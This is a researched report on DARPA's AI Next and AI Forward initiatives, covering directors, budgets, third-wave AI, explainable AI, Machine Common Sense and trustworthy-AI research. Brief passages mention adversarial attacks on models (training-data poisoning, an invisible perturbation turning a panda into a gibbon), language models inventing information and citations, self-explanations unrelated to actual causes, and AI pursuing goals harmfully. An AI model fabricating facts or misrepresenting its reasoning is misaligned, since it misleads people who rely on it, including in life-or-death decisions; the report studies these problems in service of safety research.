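# DARPA's directors and their two AI initiatives, AI Next and AI Forward

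## Who led DARPA's AI efforts and what they controlled

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the US Defense Department's agency for high-risk research, and it has funded work on artificial intelligence since the 1960s. In September 2018 its director, Steven Walker, announced AI Next, a campaign that grouped more than $2 billion of new and existing AI programs. DARPA now lists AI Next as complete. In 2023, under director Stefanie Tompkins, the agency started AI Forward, beginning with two workshops, to find research directions for AI that the military and intelligence services could trust.

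The US government founded DARPA in 1958, the year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, so that it would never again face a strategic technical surprise of that kind. DARPA still describes its mission as creating and preventing technological surprise. Its staff is small for the money it handles. In 2020 it had about 210 government employees, half of them program managers, and some 2,000 contracts, grants and other agreements, according to DARPA (2020). Outsiders do the research. A slide deck by Highnam (2018), the agency's deputy director at the time, shows 67% of the funding going to industry and 17% to universities. Congress gave DARPA $4.322 billion for fiscal 2026, and the president has requested $5.039 billion for 2027.

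### How a program starts

DARPA hires program managers for a few years to propose and run research programs. Walker described the process to reporters at the Defense Writers Group (2019), a press forum at George Washington University, and called DARPA "a bottom-up place". The leadership names the problems it cares about. Program managers then look for ideas in their own research communities and argue for money before the director and the deputy.

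Tompkins defended the same arrangement when she ran the agency. In *On Point*, an interview series from the military communications association AFCEA, she said her highest priority was to keep DARPA from becoming a top-down organization. She had a personal interest in supply chains and found when she arrived that program managers were already working on them.

An agency-wide campaign is an odd fit for DARPA because the research plans belong to the program managers, each with separate goals and teams, and nobody at the top writes a single plan for all of them. The director can announce a theme, favor it when choosing what to fund, create a faster kind of contract, and give the resulting programs a common title. Tompkins put the number of new programs at 40 to 50 a year, and Walker counted about 250 running in 2018. At that rate the portfolio turns over in five or six years, roughly the planned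 length of AI Next. A director who favored AI in every approval could therefore change much of what DARPA funds without a larger budget.

### The directors and the people who did the explaining

Six people have headed DARPA since January 2017, two of them only as acting director.

| Period | Head of DARPA | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January to November 2017 | Steven Walker | Acting |
| 8 November 2017 to 10 January 2020 | Steven Walker | 21st director |
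| January to September 2020 | Peter Highnam | Acting |
| 24 September 2020 to January 2021 | Victoria Coleman | 22nd director |
| January to March 2021 | Peter Highnam | Acting |
| 15 March 2021 to early 2025 | Stefanie Tompkins | 23rd director |
| Early 2025 to May 2025 | Rob McHenry | Acting |
| 20 May 2025 onward | Stephen Winchell | 24th director |

Most of these dates come from DARPA's own notices: DARPA (2017) for Walker, the 2020 notice for Coleman, DARPA (2021) for Tompkins and DARPA (2025) for Winchell. *DARPA head resigns moving on to industry* (Aitoro, 2019) gives Walker's last day. A biography from the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH) gives Highnam's two acting periods, Potomac Officers Club's *Stefanie Tompkins Rejoins DARPA as New Director* gives the month Coleman left, and DefenseScoop's *Trump administration picks new DARPA director* (2025) identifies McHenry. The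 notice of Coleman's swearing-in wrongly has Walker leaving in January 2019, when Walker was still taking questions as director that May. DARPA's leadership page, which already uses the office names adopted in May 2026, lists Winchell as director, and there is no sign of a change since.

The directors who launched the two AI initiatives came from other fields. Walker is an aerospace engineer who made his career in hypersonic flight, and Tompkins is a geologist and former Army intelligence officer who had already spent about a decade at DARPA. The two directors who had worked in AI had less to do with either launch. Coleman had been chief executive of Atlas AI, a startup that applied deep learning to satellite data, but she led DARPA for only about four months. Winchell, formerly chief engineer of Project Maven, a Pentagon algorithmic warfare team, arrived two years after AI Forward began.

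Someone below the director usually gave the detailed account of DARPA's AI work. For AI Next that was Highnam, who holds a doctorate in computer science from Carnegie Mellon. When Walker made Highnam deputy in January 2018, DARPA's notice (2018) listed AI first among the fields the new deputy would help advance. At the launch eight months later, Walker credited Highnam with leading the campaign, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Director Unveils AI Next Initiative to Focus on Third-Wave Artificial Intelligence*. Highnam presented the strategy in October 2018 and explained it to a Senate subcommittee the next March in written testimony, *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* (Highnam, 2019). When a reporter asked Walker at the May 2019 press session how AI Next was going, Walker left the question to Highnam.

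Highnam stayed as deputy until October 2022. He served under all three permanent directors who held office during the campaign's first four years, so he is probably a better guide to what it was meant to achieve than any one of them.

AI Forward was run from a level lower still, in the Information Innovation Office (I2O), the technical office that handles computing and AI. Kathleen Fisher, the office's director, and Matt Turek, her deputy, led it under Tompkins. A 2023 remark about trustworthy AI that the press attributes to "DARPA" may well be one of theirs, and not necessarily a position that Tompkins set out. I2O has since returned to an earlier name, the Information Processing Techniques Office. DARPA (2026) announced the change in May 2026, with Patrick Lincoln as director.

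### What the $2 billion was

Walker unveiled AI Next on 7 September 2018, in closing remarks at a symposium for DARPA's 60th anniversary. Its stated aim was "third-wave" AI, the agency's name for hoped-for systems that understand context, adapt to new situations and explain themselves. According to the announcement (DARPA, 2018), the agency also wanted to automate Defense Department paperwork, for instance by vetting a security clearance in a week or approving a software system for use in a day. It wanted AI that was more reliable, harder to attack, and needed less electricity and training data.

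The official wording was "more than $2 billion" for "new and existing programs", spread over several years. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Walker, speaking the same day, called it a "five-year, almost $2 billion plan" that would cover all of DARPA's AI investments. Highnam later gave the figure as $2 billion over five years. Neither the announcement nor Walker's reported remarks included a figure for new money, which matters much more than whether the total was above or below $2 billion.

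Budget documents partly explain the $2 billion figure for AI Next. In its first request after the launch, for fiscal 2020, DARPA asked for $409 million for AI research and development, Inside Defense reported. Five years at that level would total $2.05 billion. The headline figure therefore reflects the size of a portfolio rather than a $2 billion increase in spending.

Inside Defense reported a requested increase of $65 million for DARPA's main AI portfolio, alongside other increases and new starts elsewhere in the budget. In its budget justification, DARPA (2019) attributed growth in its information and communications line to new AI programs, and recorded $25 million that Congress had added for AI in fiscal 2019. The White House then gave DARPA's AI figure for fiscal 2021 as $459 million, a further increase of $50 million.

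If DARPA got the extra $65 million each year for five years, the total would be $325 million, about a sixth of the campaign. This rough estimate could be too low, because it leaves out the other increases and the further rise in 2021. It could also be too high, because most of these figures were requests, which Congress does not always grant. New programs are weak evidence of new money, because DARPA can fund them with money from programs that have ended.

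DARPA's AI funding is hard to measure precisely because the government did not keep usable accounts of it. According to Acquisition Talk's *CRS report on artificial intelligence China and acquisition* (2019), the defense budget had no separate line for AI, so the projects were scattered across many programs. NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research, left DARPA out of its first published count of government AI spending because the figures were not available. Outside counts depended on the search terms. Inside Defense gave a figure of $409 million for DARPA, while Bloomberg Government's *Finding Artificial Intelligence Money in the Fiscal 2020 Budget* searched budget documents for AI keywords and found $506 million for the same year, nearly a quarter more.

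### Counting the programs

At the launch, DARPA said it had more than 20 programs trying to advance the state of the art in AI and more than 60 others that applied AI in some capacity. Walker's figure that day, 80 AI-related programs out of 250, is the sum of the two. In May 2019 Highnam gave roughly the same number, about a third of the 250, and said it included programs that built new AI technologies, programs that made existing ones more robust, and "aggressive applications".

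A third of the programs involved AI, but AI made up only about 11% of DARPA's budget request for fiscal 2020. The request included $409 million for AI, and the total was $3.6 billion, according to AIP, the American Institute of Physics. The most likely explanation is that most of the 60 programs applying AI were about something else, such as prosthetic limbs or radio spectrum, and the budget counted little of their cost as AI.

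The plan's $2 billion can't have covered the full cost of every program involving AI, although Walker said the plan included all of DARPA's AI investments. Highnam's slides showed 92% of a $3.4 billion budget going to projects, or about $12.5 million a year for each of 250 programs. At that average, 80 programs would cost $1 billion a year, or $5 billion over the five-year campaign. The $2 billion could have paid for about 30 at a time.

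Later, DARPA's *AI Next* page, where the agency now marks the campaign complete, described a portfolio of "some 50 new and existing programs", more than the original 20 but fewer than the 80. The figure may combine the core programs of 2018 with those that DARPA started afterward. Highnam counted ten new AI programs in the first eight months, and a few more years of new starts would bring the total to about 50. This is a guess, because the page doesn't list the programs or give DARPA's final spending.

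The campaign's boundaries were also unclear. A second DARPA page, *AI Next Campaign*, cites the Electronics Resurgence Initiative as an example of existing work that used AI. That initiative was a separate effort to improve American microelectronics, which DARPA advertised at $1.5 billion over three years. Adding that sum to the campaign's headline figure may count some money twice.

The usually cited figure for 2023 is that roughly 70% of DARPA's programs used AI. Compared with a third in 2019, this suggests that AI had spread through most of the agency's work, but it doesn't show that research on AI itself had doubled. If any use of AI is enough for a program to count, a biology project that adopts a standard machine-learning tool raises the percentage as much as a new attempt to build AI that can explain its answers. Neither percentage can be compared with the "some 50", which counts members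 of a campaign.

### AI Exploration awards

AI Exploration (AIE) changed how DARPA operated more than any other part of AI Next, and it was also one of the cheapest parts. DARPA uses its small, fast awards to test whether new ideas in AI are feasible. The agency first announced AIE in July 2018, two months before AI Next, and renewed it in August 2019.

Highnam explained the process at the May 2019 press session. DARPA posts a topic, researchers send in proposals, and the agency makes awards within 90 days of the posting. It can move that quickly by using "other transactions", a form of agreement that avoids most of the usual federal contracting rules. Each award was worth up to $1 million and lasted 18 months to two years. The topics ranged from building physics into AI systems to keeping electrodes calibrated as scar tissue forms around them in the body. Highnam gave the example of a master's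 student who could help write a proposal, have funding and equipment within three months, and do the research before graduating.

By then DARPA had given out close to $50 million in about eight months. Each award was capped at $1 million, so there were roughly 50 or more. They accounted for only about 2.5% of the $2 billion, so most of the money went elsewhere. DARPA used these awards to find out which ideas deserved a full program. One purpose listed in Highnam's slides from the previous October was to "quantify risks" before larger programs began.

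This suited an agency that gets its ideas from researchers. Walker and Highnam could choose the topics and the speed, then wait for proposals. They had little alternative, because the campaign's central idea was still unsettled. Eight months after Walker announced the campaign to build the third wave of AI, Highnam told the reporters, "We don't know what the third wave is going to look like yet."

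## Third-wave AI, the idea behind AI Next

DARPA had been using the term "third wave" for about three years when Highnam said this. Its definition listed the abilities a third-wave system should have but was much vaguer about how to build one.

### The three waves

Arati Prabhakar, Walker's predecessor as director, gave the shortest version of the third-wave idea in *Powerful But Limited*, an undated set of slides. John Launchbury, who ran I2O at the time, gave a longer one in Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*. Both rated AI systems on four abilities: perceiving, learning, reasoning, and abstracting, which means applying knowledge from one domain in another.

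| | First wave | Second wave | Third wave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DARPA's name for it | Handcrafted knowledge | Statistical learning | Contextual adaptation |
| How it works | Engineers write rules for a well-defined domain | Engineers build a statistical model and train it on large amounts of data | The system builds models that explain classes of real-world phenomena |
| Main weakness | Cannot learn and handles uncertainty poorly | Reasons very little and has no grasp of context | Did not yet exist |
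| Example | TurboTax, a tax program | Face recognition | A hoped-for reader of handwriting that learns from one or two examples |
| Highnam's word | Describe | Recognize | Explain |

Launchbury could cite only early research for the third wave. A second-wave system needs 50,000 or more examples to read handwriting well. A third-wave system instead starts with a model of how a hand moves to form each digit and finds the movement that best fits the mark on the page. Launchbury also wanted an image classifier that could list the ears, paws and fur as reasons for the label "cat".

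Launchbury cited DARPA's desert races for driverless vehicles as evidence that a new kind of AI can remove the limits of an old one. In 2004 no vehicle got further than eight miles, because the vision systems could not reliably distinguish shadows from rocks. Five vehicles finished in 2005, after teams turned to probabilistic methods that learned from the sensor data. Launchbury still thought the older methods were useful, and he expected the third wave to combine rules with statistics.

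Highnam's one-word labels come from the May 2019 session of the Defense Writers Group. By "explain" he meant giving an answer that fits what the user is trying to do and gives the user reason to trust it. He traced this idea to J.C.R. Licklider, who in 1960 proposed turning the computer from a tool into a partner and later oversaw early AI research as a DARPA program manager. Highnam compared the user's trust to a driver's confidence that the brakes will work.

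These officials described the third wave somewhat differently. Launchbury described a kind of model, Highnam defined it in Senate testimony as the ability to "reason in context", and Walker told the reporters it was about people and machines becoming partners. A program could combine rules with statistics and still work poorly with people.

The scheme nevertheless became DARPA's standard account of its history. In June 2020, during Highnam's first period as acting director, AI Magazine (2020) published a special issue on the agency, with five articles on the three waves and a closing commentary by Highnam on DARPA's vision for AI. According to the issue's introduction, DARPA had wanted machines that could perceive, reason, learn, explain their decisions, adapt to changing surroundings and follow human ethical rules, all in real time. The introduction also described an attempt in the 1980s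 to combine such abilities, which failed and left researchers working on them separately for decades. The third wave was in part a new attempt to combine them.

### The five areas of AI Next

In March 2019 Highnam described the campaign's five areas to the Senate subcommittee. "New capabilities" applied existing AI to tasks such as detecting fraudulent images and recognizing targets. "Robust AI" studied how AI systems fail, which Highnam said was poorly understood. He called success in this area essential for the department to deploy AI, especially with units in the field. "Adversarial AI" dealt with deliberate attacks, such as corrupting training data or altering inputs in ways that would not fool a person.

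"High-performance AI" concerned how much electricity and data AI uses. Highnam reported that DARPA had demonstrated analog processing of AI algorithms with 1,000 times the speed and power efficiency of leading digital processors. Only the last area, "next-generation AI", covered the third wave itself, meaning systems that explain their actions and reason with common sense.

The other four areas would make sense even if machine learning needed no successor, so AI Next could deliver much of what it promised without a third wave. Some of the third-wave work also predated the campaign. In 2017, DARPA announced Lifelong Learning Machines, a program to develop systems that keep learning while in use without losing what they already know.

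### The argument for new methods

In DARPA's launch announcement, Walker argued for the third wave on the grounds that machines lack contextual reasoning, so "their training must cover every eventuality", which Walker called costly and "ultimately impossible". To justify a research campaign on this basis, one must also accept that more data will not supply the missing context, common sense or explanations, and that DARPA should therefore pay for different methods.

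Taken literally, Walker's starting point is wrong, because the purpose of machine learning is to handle cases that were not in the training data, as Highnam's testimony described. It is more accurate to say that learned systems can fail badly when conditions differ even slightly from those in training. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, gave an example from their work for DARPA. They trained an agent to play the Atari game Amidar until it consistently finished all or most of the first level. The agent had memorized good moves for familiar situations, so its score plummeted whenever they removed enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited, or moved the player elsewhere, even when the change should have made the game easier.

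The same team also showed that variety in training helps. In CoinRun, a game designed to provide many versions of the same task, one algorithm succeeded in 90% of new versions after training on 10,000 others, and an older algorithm succeeded in 80%. So training does not have to cover every version for an algorithm to handle most new ones.

Covering every eventuality is impossible, which matters more to a military than to most users because an opponent will look for the gaps. Launchbury gave the example of a panda picture to which an engineer had added a distortion invisible to people. The vision system then identified the panda as a gibbon with 99% certainty. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A New Wave of Artificial Intelligence* reported that Prabhakar had similarly complained at an Atlantic Council event that when the best systems are wrong, "they're wrong in ways that no human would ever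 be wrong".

The case for a separate third wave depends largely on the claim about data. If enough text and computing power can produce common sense, that case is much weaker. DARPA funded research directly relevant to this question, and the results are mixed.

The final step in the argument is that DARPA should fund this research, which needs a further reason because companies also fund new methods. Highnam's reason was that research worldwide was concentrating on the second wave and its commercial uses. Turek later gave a better one in CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024). The leading models learn from essentially all the data on the internet, and the Defense Department would find it hard to match that with its own data. The department also cannot always choose where it uses AI, because an adversary may force the decision. These problems would justify some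 government research even if commercial methods kept improving.

### Explainable AI

Explainable AI (XAI), created by program manager David Gunning, was one of the two programs Highnam named in 2019 as examples of third-wave work. In *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe its aim as AI that users could understand and "appropriately" trust. Appropriate trust means relying on a system where it works and overruling it where it doesn't, so an explanation that only makes people trust the system more can do harm.

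The research teams took three approaches. Some modified neural networks so that their internal features were easier to explain. Others used more structured models that people can inspect. A third group kept the original model unchanged and experimented with its inputs and outputs to infer a simpler model that approximated it.

Turek, who ran XAI for its last couple of years, summarized the user studies in a slide presentation, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. The studies had 12,700 participants. About 10,800 did the experiments unsupervised, for instance on Amazon's crowdwork site, and a researcher guided the other 1,900. People preferred systems that gave explanations. But the explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong.

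That last finding is the most encouraging for appropriate trust, because it suggests that explanations helped people catch errors. A preference for explanations is much weaker evidence. The slides give no overall figure for how much understanding or performance improved, so the number of participants mostly shows how much work the teams did.

In one study, radiologists saw examples chosen to show how an algorithm diagnosed a collapsed lung, and they became better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting the condition. This is evidence that they understood the algorithm, which is different from diagnosing the condition better. A technique called guided zoom compared the evidence behind a classification with the evidence the network had used in training. It raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on a set of bird images and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft.

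Druce and colleagues ran one of the more direct tests of trust. Experienced players of the video game StarCraft II could choose when to hand control to an AI helper. The researchers measured the players' performance without the AI, with it, and again after they had seen explanations of its behavior. They found no evidence that the AI significantly improved performance before the explanations. Afterward, players better understood when the AI would do well or badly, and their joint scores rose. This result is close to what DARPA wanted, although it concerns one small game and one kind of AI.

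By contrast, the Amidar agent's moves had no consistent reasons behind them, a problem that better explanation software would not have fixed. Druce and colleagues compared the agent to an actor who storms out of the room because the script says so.

XAI therefore supports only part of DARPA's case. Several of its methods gave useful explanations of ordinary neural networks, so second-wave systems were not inherently unexplainable. But it is harder to establish that an explanation is true than that people find it helpful. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Turek for CSIS, pointed out that a language model's explanation of its own answer often bears no resemblance to what actually caused the answer. Turek agreed that much work remained.

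### Machine Common Sense

DARPA launched Machine Common Sense in October 2018, a month after AI Next. In the National Press Foundation's *An Inside Look at the Agency Funding the Pentagon’s Next-Generation Technology*, John Everett, deputy director of I2O, illustrated the need for common sense with the example of a household robot told to "pick up the living room". A person knows this means picking up toys and clothes. Highnam's example was a machine adviser in a war zone, which would need to take account of what each person already knew, because people under stress would soon switch off a system that kept stating the obvious.

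*Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (Gunning, 2018) discusses two earlier attempts to give machines common sense. Cyc was a 35-year effort to write common sense down as logic, and NELL was a program that had been reading the web since January 2010 and had collected 120 million uncertain "beliefs". Neither had produced a generally useful service. Gunning thought that perhaps the most critical gap was the lack of concepts grounded in perception and movement. When people are asked whether an elephant fits through a doorway, they probably picture the attempt, and he expected machines to need something similar.

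In one of the program's two tracks, DARPA sought models that learn from experience as a baby does, and would test them against what developmental psychologists know about children up to 18 months old. For instance, infants come to expect that hidden objects still exist and that other people have goals. Researchers detect these expectations by showing babies something impossible and recording their surprise. DARPA planned to test the models first on the same kind of prediction, then on learning about a new object, person or place, and finally on solving problems.

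*IntPhys* (2018) describes the benchmark for the program's first evaluation. A system watches short videos and gives each a plausibility score. Some videos show physically impossible events, such as an object vanishing behind a screen or changing shape. All the training videos show possible events, so a system cannot learn from examples what impossible ones look like.

The other track was to build a store of general knowledge by reading the web. It aimed to match the knowledge of an average adult, as measured by tests from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle. These included questions about physical tasks and social situations, and a test called aNLI, in which the system picks the more likely explanation of an event.

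Language models did well on this second set of tests. By January 2022 they had the leading results on aNLI and on Social IQA, the test of social situations, according to *Evaluating Machine Common Sense via Cloze Testing* (2022). That is a weaker achievement than matching an average adult, which was DARPA's standard. The paper's criticism was that improvement usually came from adding parameters and training samples, without a theory connecting the scores to grounded knowledge. DARPA's solicitation for the program, *Machine Common Sense*, had excluded research that would mainly produce "evolutionary improvements", and making an existing kind of model bigger seems to fit that description.

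This is fairly strong evidence against Gunning's expectation, at least for knowledge that written questions can test. Models trained on text made rapid progress without the perceptual grounding that he thought critical. But the high scores alone can't rule out the possibility that the tests were easier than they looked and that the models exploited patterns in the wording.

The infant track had different results. In June 2022, DARPA (2022) reported that robots trained only in simulation had become better at grasping objects, adapting to obstacles and changing gait. David Moore, a developmental psychologist on the evaluation team, later gave a talk that he called a post-mortem of the program. The abstract of Moore's *What Developmental Science brings to the creation of Artificial General Intelligence* mentions weaknesses of current AI that the program had highlighted, but gives no scores.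 The notes to a podcast with Moore, Human Centered's *Can AI Take Common Sense from a Baby?*, state more directly that tools built on language models still lacked a baby's ability to generalize to new situations without words or extra training. Apparently, a model can answer an adult's questions about the physical world without yet understanding that world as an infant does.

### What large language models did to the idea

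ChatGPT came out in November 2022, about four years into AI Next. In March 2023, Turek told DefenseScoop (*How DARPA's AI Forward program seeks 'new directions'*) that models like it belonged to the second wave and that he had not seen a successful third-wave system. He thought the third wave had become more important because an AI system that does not understand the context of a goal may pursue it in harmful ways.

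Turek's classification was reasonable as a description of how the models work, since they learn statistical patterns from data, which is what DARPA had always meant by the second wave. But the scheme also described the limits of second-wave systems, and the models fit that description much less well. They could hold a conversation, write working code and take on a new task from a short description. Launchbury had expected much of that to come from a different kind of system.

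A year later Turek discussed the scaling hypothesis, the idea that larger models with more data will keep becoming more intelligent. Researchers have measured that models get steadily better at predicting the next word, or fragment of a word, as they grow. Proponents also claim that good enough prediction requires an internal model of the world. Turek said he did not know how far scaling could go and had never been less certain about the right technical approach. He was skeptical that existing methods guaranteed anything like broad human-level intelligence, and thought better algorithms would be critical.

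By late 2026 AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Prabhakar's slide about the second wave listed "minimal reasoning ability", which is no longer true of these models. The progress since 2024 does not refute Turek's narrower doubt that scaling alone would be enough, because developers also changed how they train models, for instance by rewarding correct solutions to hard problems.

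DARPA's natural reply is that capable systems can still be unreliable. A model that proves a theorem can still state a false fact with confidence, and a good average score is little help to someone whose life depends on a single answer. Launchbury had called second-wave systems "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable", and Turek made the same point about ChatGPT and life-or-death decisions. Unreliability is a good reason to keep funding research, but it is a weaker defense of the third wave, because Highnam's own plan put reliability under robust AI, the work of finishing the second wave. The 2018 argument was that machine learning could not reason in context, and that claim has held up poorly.

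DARPA used "third wave" mostly as a label. It set no date for the third wave's arrival and no score for judging whether it had arrived, and its officials defined it variously by method, by ability and by the user's relationship with the machine. Turek could keep ChatGPT in the second wave because of how it was built, and by that criterion it would have stayed there however capable it was. The testable forecasts were in the individual programs. Gunning's was the clearest, and it was probably wrong about the kind of common sense that written questions can measure.

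## Trustworthy AI, the idea behind AI Forward

When DARPA started AI Forward in 2023, it still wanted to get beyond second-wave AI, but in the February announcement it asked the more practical question of how to build AI systems "that people can trust" (DARPA, 2023). Taken literally, that goal is too easy to meet, because people often trust systems that don't deserve it.

DARPA's definition of trustworthy AI was more demanding. According to its *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*, the technology has to operate reliably, interact appropriately with people, and meet national security and social needs ethically. Reliability is a property of the system, while trust is a user's belief about the system and can be mistaken.

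### A confident wrong answer

Suppose a commander has to send a convoy down one of two roads and asks an AI assistant which is clear. The assistant fluently and confidently recommends the northern road, but it has relied on last week's report, and the enemy has mined the road since then. If the commander sends the convoy north, he or she has trusted an assistant that wasn't trustworthy. A more polished assistant would be easier to believe, but the road would be just as dangerous. Too little trust can also get people killed, since a commander who has given up on the assistant may ignore it when it is right.

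*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), research that DARPA funded after AI Forward, measured how often doctors accepted an AI's wrong diagnoses and rejected its correct ones. Each doctor worked through 30 cases. In each, the doctor made a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence, gave a final answer, learned the correct one, and then rated their trust in the AI. The researchers looked at cases where the doctor at first disagreed with the AI. When the AI was wrong, doctors with high trust switched to its answer 26% of the time, compared with 8% when trust was lower. When the AI was right, doctors with low trust rejected its answer 68% of the time, compared with 40% when trust was higher.

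The doctors were right about 74% of the time on their own, and the simulated assistant about 71%, so always accepting its advice would have been as unwise as always ignoring it. The researchers did not assign trust at random, so some of the difference between moments of high and low trust may come from the kinds of doctors who trust AI.

### Betting lives on AI

I2O, the DARPA office that ran AI Forward, had a stricter standard. In a podcast notice, DARPA (2023) said the office's goal was AI that people can trust with their lives "and not be foolish to do so". Turek repeated the idea to CSIS a year later, describing AI that people could bet their lives on.

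The word "foolish" makes this a test of evidence. A commander who follows a guess and survives still made a foolish bet. Jumping with a properly packed parachute is not foolish, even though parachutes occasionally fail. The test therefore requires good reason to believe, before the bet, that failure is rare enough. DARPA attached no failure rate or operating conditions to the phrase, so it is a reasonable goal but can't be used to decide whether a particular system passes.

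Turek did not expect companies to meet this standard by themselves. He told Luckenbaugh in *DARPA Hosts Workshops To Develop 'Trustworthy AI'* that commercial systems could probably handle low-risk decisions and were good at drafting documents. Summarizing intelligence reports is riskier than similar drafting tasks because language models sometimes invented information and citations, which Turek said would amount to fraud in intelligence work. At CSIS he also counted a life-or-death recommendation as critical even if a person must approve it. The doctors' results support him on this, because the doctors accepted some of the AI's mistakes even though they had the final say in every case.

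### The three research thrusts

DARPA divided the research into foundational theory, AI engineering and human-AI teaming. Turek explained the need for the first two to DefenseScoop by comparing building AI to building a bridge. Engineers know what load a bridge must carry and how far it must span. They divide the structure into parts, use standards to choose beams that will hold without bending too much, and know that the parts will work together. AI builders rely mainly on trial and error, as if they put up a bridge, drove cars and trucks over it, rebuilt it differently if it fell down, and accepted the design once the bridge stayed up.

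That method can mislead because a bridge that has carried a hundred trucks may still collapse under a heavier one. Similarly, a thousand correct answers about roads are limited evidence that the next answer will be correct, especially if an enemy has planted a false report.

Foundational theory would have to supply the missing limits, for instance by showing that a certain kind of system, under stated conditions, errs at most once in 10,000 uses. Knowing that larger models predict the next word better is little help in deciding whether the northern road is safe.

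AI engineering would have to supply parts with known properties and rules for combining them. The convoy assistant might have one part that finds reports, another that checks their dates and a third that writes the answer. Each part could pass its own tests and the assistant could still fail if the third left out a warning about an old report. Turek wanted builders to know how such parts would behave once combined.

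Researchers working on human-AI teaming would have to show that the commander and the assistant make better decisions together than either would alone, including when the assistant is wrong. DARPA described the goal as AI that could be a "fluent, intuitive, trustworthy" teammate. These qualities can conflict, since fluency helps make a wrong answer convincing. None of the thrusts dealt directly with the ethical part of DARPA's definition, although Tompkins had a separate effort on the ethical, legal and societal implications of technology.

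Turek was right about the state of the field, and it had not changed much two years later. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares the goal to the safety standards for jet engines and nuclear reactors, and concludes that current methods cannot give strong assurances about how frontier AI systems will behave. It also suggests a more modest use of mathematical proof: verifying the software that surrounds or contains a model. For example, engineers might prove that the convoy assistant can never issue an order itself, without proving that its advice is good.

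The bridge comparison makes the problem look easier than it is in one respect. Engineers can write down what a bridge has to do, but nobody can fully specify what counts as good advice to a commander. A mathematical guarantee about an AI system could therefore be correct without ensuring that the system's advice is good.

### The 2023 workshops

DARPA held a virtual workshop from June 13 to 16, 2023, and a second in Boston from July 31 to August 2. In DARPA's *AI Forward Recap Q&A* (2023), Fisher said that applicants wrote about their expertise and the ideas they thought most important. A panel of government AI experts then chose people who seemed able to come up with new ideas, and aimed for a mix of backgrounds.

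Each workshop had 100 places because KnowInnovation, the company running them, advised that it could not manage more people in the time available. Turek had told Luckenbaugh that he expected DARPA to accept 25% to 30% of applicants. If it did, roughly 670 to 800 people applied.

DARPA turned away people who only wanted to watch, because it thought they would make participants less engaged. The participants began with prompts such as "Wouldn't it be great if", wrote their ideas on sticky notes and grouped similar ones on a wall. Small groups then worked out what an idea would require and what might make it impossible, while other people had the job of looking for weaknesses. The groups kept developing the ideas that enough people were enthusiastic about. This process reduced some 800 ideas, many overlapping, to 35. Participants wrote three-page white papers and made ten-minute videos about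 their ideas.

Fisher listed three themes that came up most often:

- human-AI alignment, including systems that recognize what a person intends and ways to describe intent formally
- how to characterize social norms, values and human qualities such as creativity
- how to detect and defend against the "weaponization of values"

Attacks carried out with AI were another popular subject. Fisher's other examples included better evaluation, AI that can reason about its own strengths and weaknesses, groups of specialized systems instead of a single large one, and AI that needs fewer resources.

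The process identified ideas that a selected group of experts found promising after a few days together, but it didn't test whether those ideas would work or whether researchers in general would have chosen the same ones. Ideas survived partly because participants were enthusiastic about them, and a lively format probably favors ideas that are easy to explain over slow mathematical work. Fisher's top themes are consistent with this, since they are mostly about people and values, and none is the kind of theory Turek called for in his bridge comparison. Fisher called the format "wildly successful" and reported that participants found it interesting and valued the relationships they formed, but this is better evidence that the workshop went well than that it led to good research choices.

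### The three exploratory projects

In October 2023 Fisher said that DARPA was on track to launch three AI Exploration topics from the workshops, one more than planned. They were Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions (FACT), Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams (EMHAT) and Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery (FoundSci). DARPA states on each topic's page that the AI Forward workshops informed it.

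FACT came most directly from an idea Fisher had mentioned, slowing people down so that an AI's confident tone does not lull them. According to DARPA's *Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions*, companies have an incentive to make AI easy to use, which can lead people to accept its answers uncritically. DARPA wanted systems that would identify the assumptions on each side of a conversation and raise them at the right moment. The convoy assistant might tell the commander that it was assuming last week's report still held, and ask whether that was valid.

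Several university teams worked on this. In *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework*, Nath, Graff and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to detect when people working together hold contradictory beliefs, and to prompt them to re-examine the evidence without giving them the answer. Good examples were scarce. In recordings of 500 groups solving a logic puzzle, people probed each other's reasoning only about three and a half times per group, so the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, generate tens of thousands of training examples, and people checked a small sample. The resulting model beat models trained with other methods on three benchmarks. The benchmarks used recorded or simulated conversations, so the result shows that the model wrote better prompts, but does not show whether real teams would make better decisions with it.

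Srinivasan and Thomason studied the decisions people made with advice from an AI assistant. When a person's trust was low, the assistant gave reasons for its advice, and when trust was high, it gave reasons the advice might be wrong. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved the accuracy of decisions by up to 20%. Forced pauses also made people less likely to accept bad advice, but didn't help those who trusted the assistant too little. They found similar benefits when they replaced the simulated assistant with a real language model.

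This is the best evidence from AI Forward, but it would be hard to apply to the commander. The participants reported their trust after every case, and the researchers could not reliably infer it from behavior alone. Participants also learned the right answer immediately, while a commander may not find out for days. Friction makes an unreliable assistant safer to use but no more accurate, so it meets the part of DARPA's definition about interacting appropriately with people and leaves reliability to other research.

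*Better Slow than Sorry* (İnan, Sicilia and colleagues, 2025) also reported that well-placed friction helped people complete tasks and helped the system identify what they wanted. The researchers were from Northeastern University, the University of Illinois and the University of Southern California.

Through EMHAT, DARPA wanted to use generative AI to create "digital twins", simulated people who would work with AI systems on tasks resembling military ones. According to DARPA's *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams*, researchers would measure how often the teams completed their tasks and how the AI adapted to its human partners. Bennet (2024) reported in *DARPA Issues RFI for Human-Machine Teaming Research Opportunity* that DARPA was still accepting proposals in 2024.

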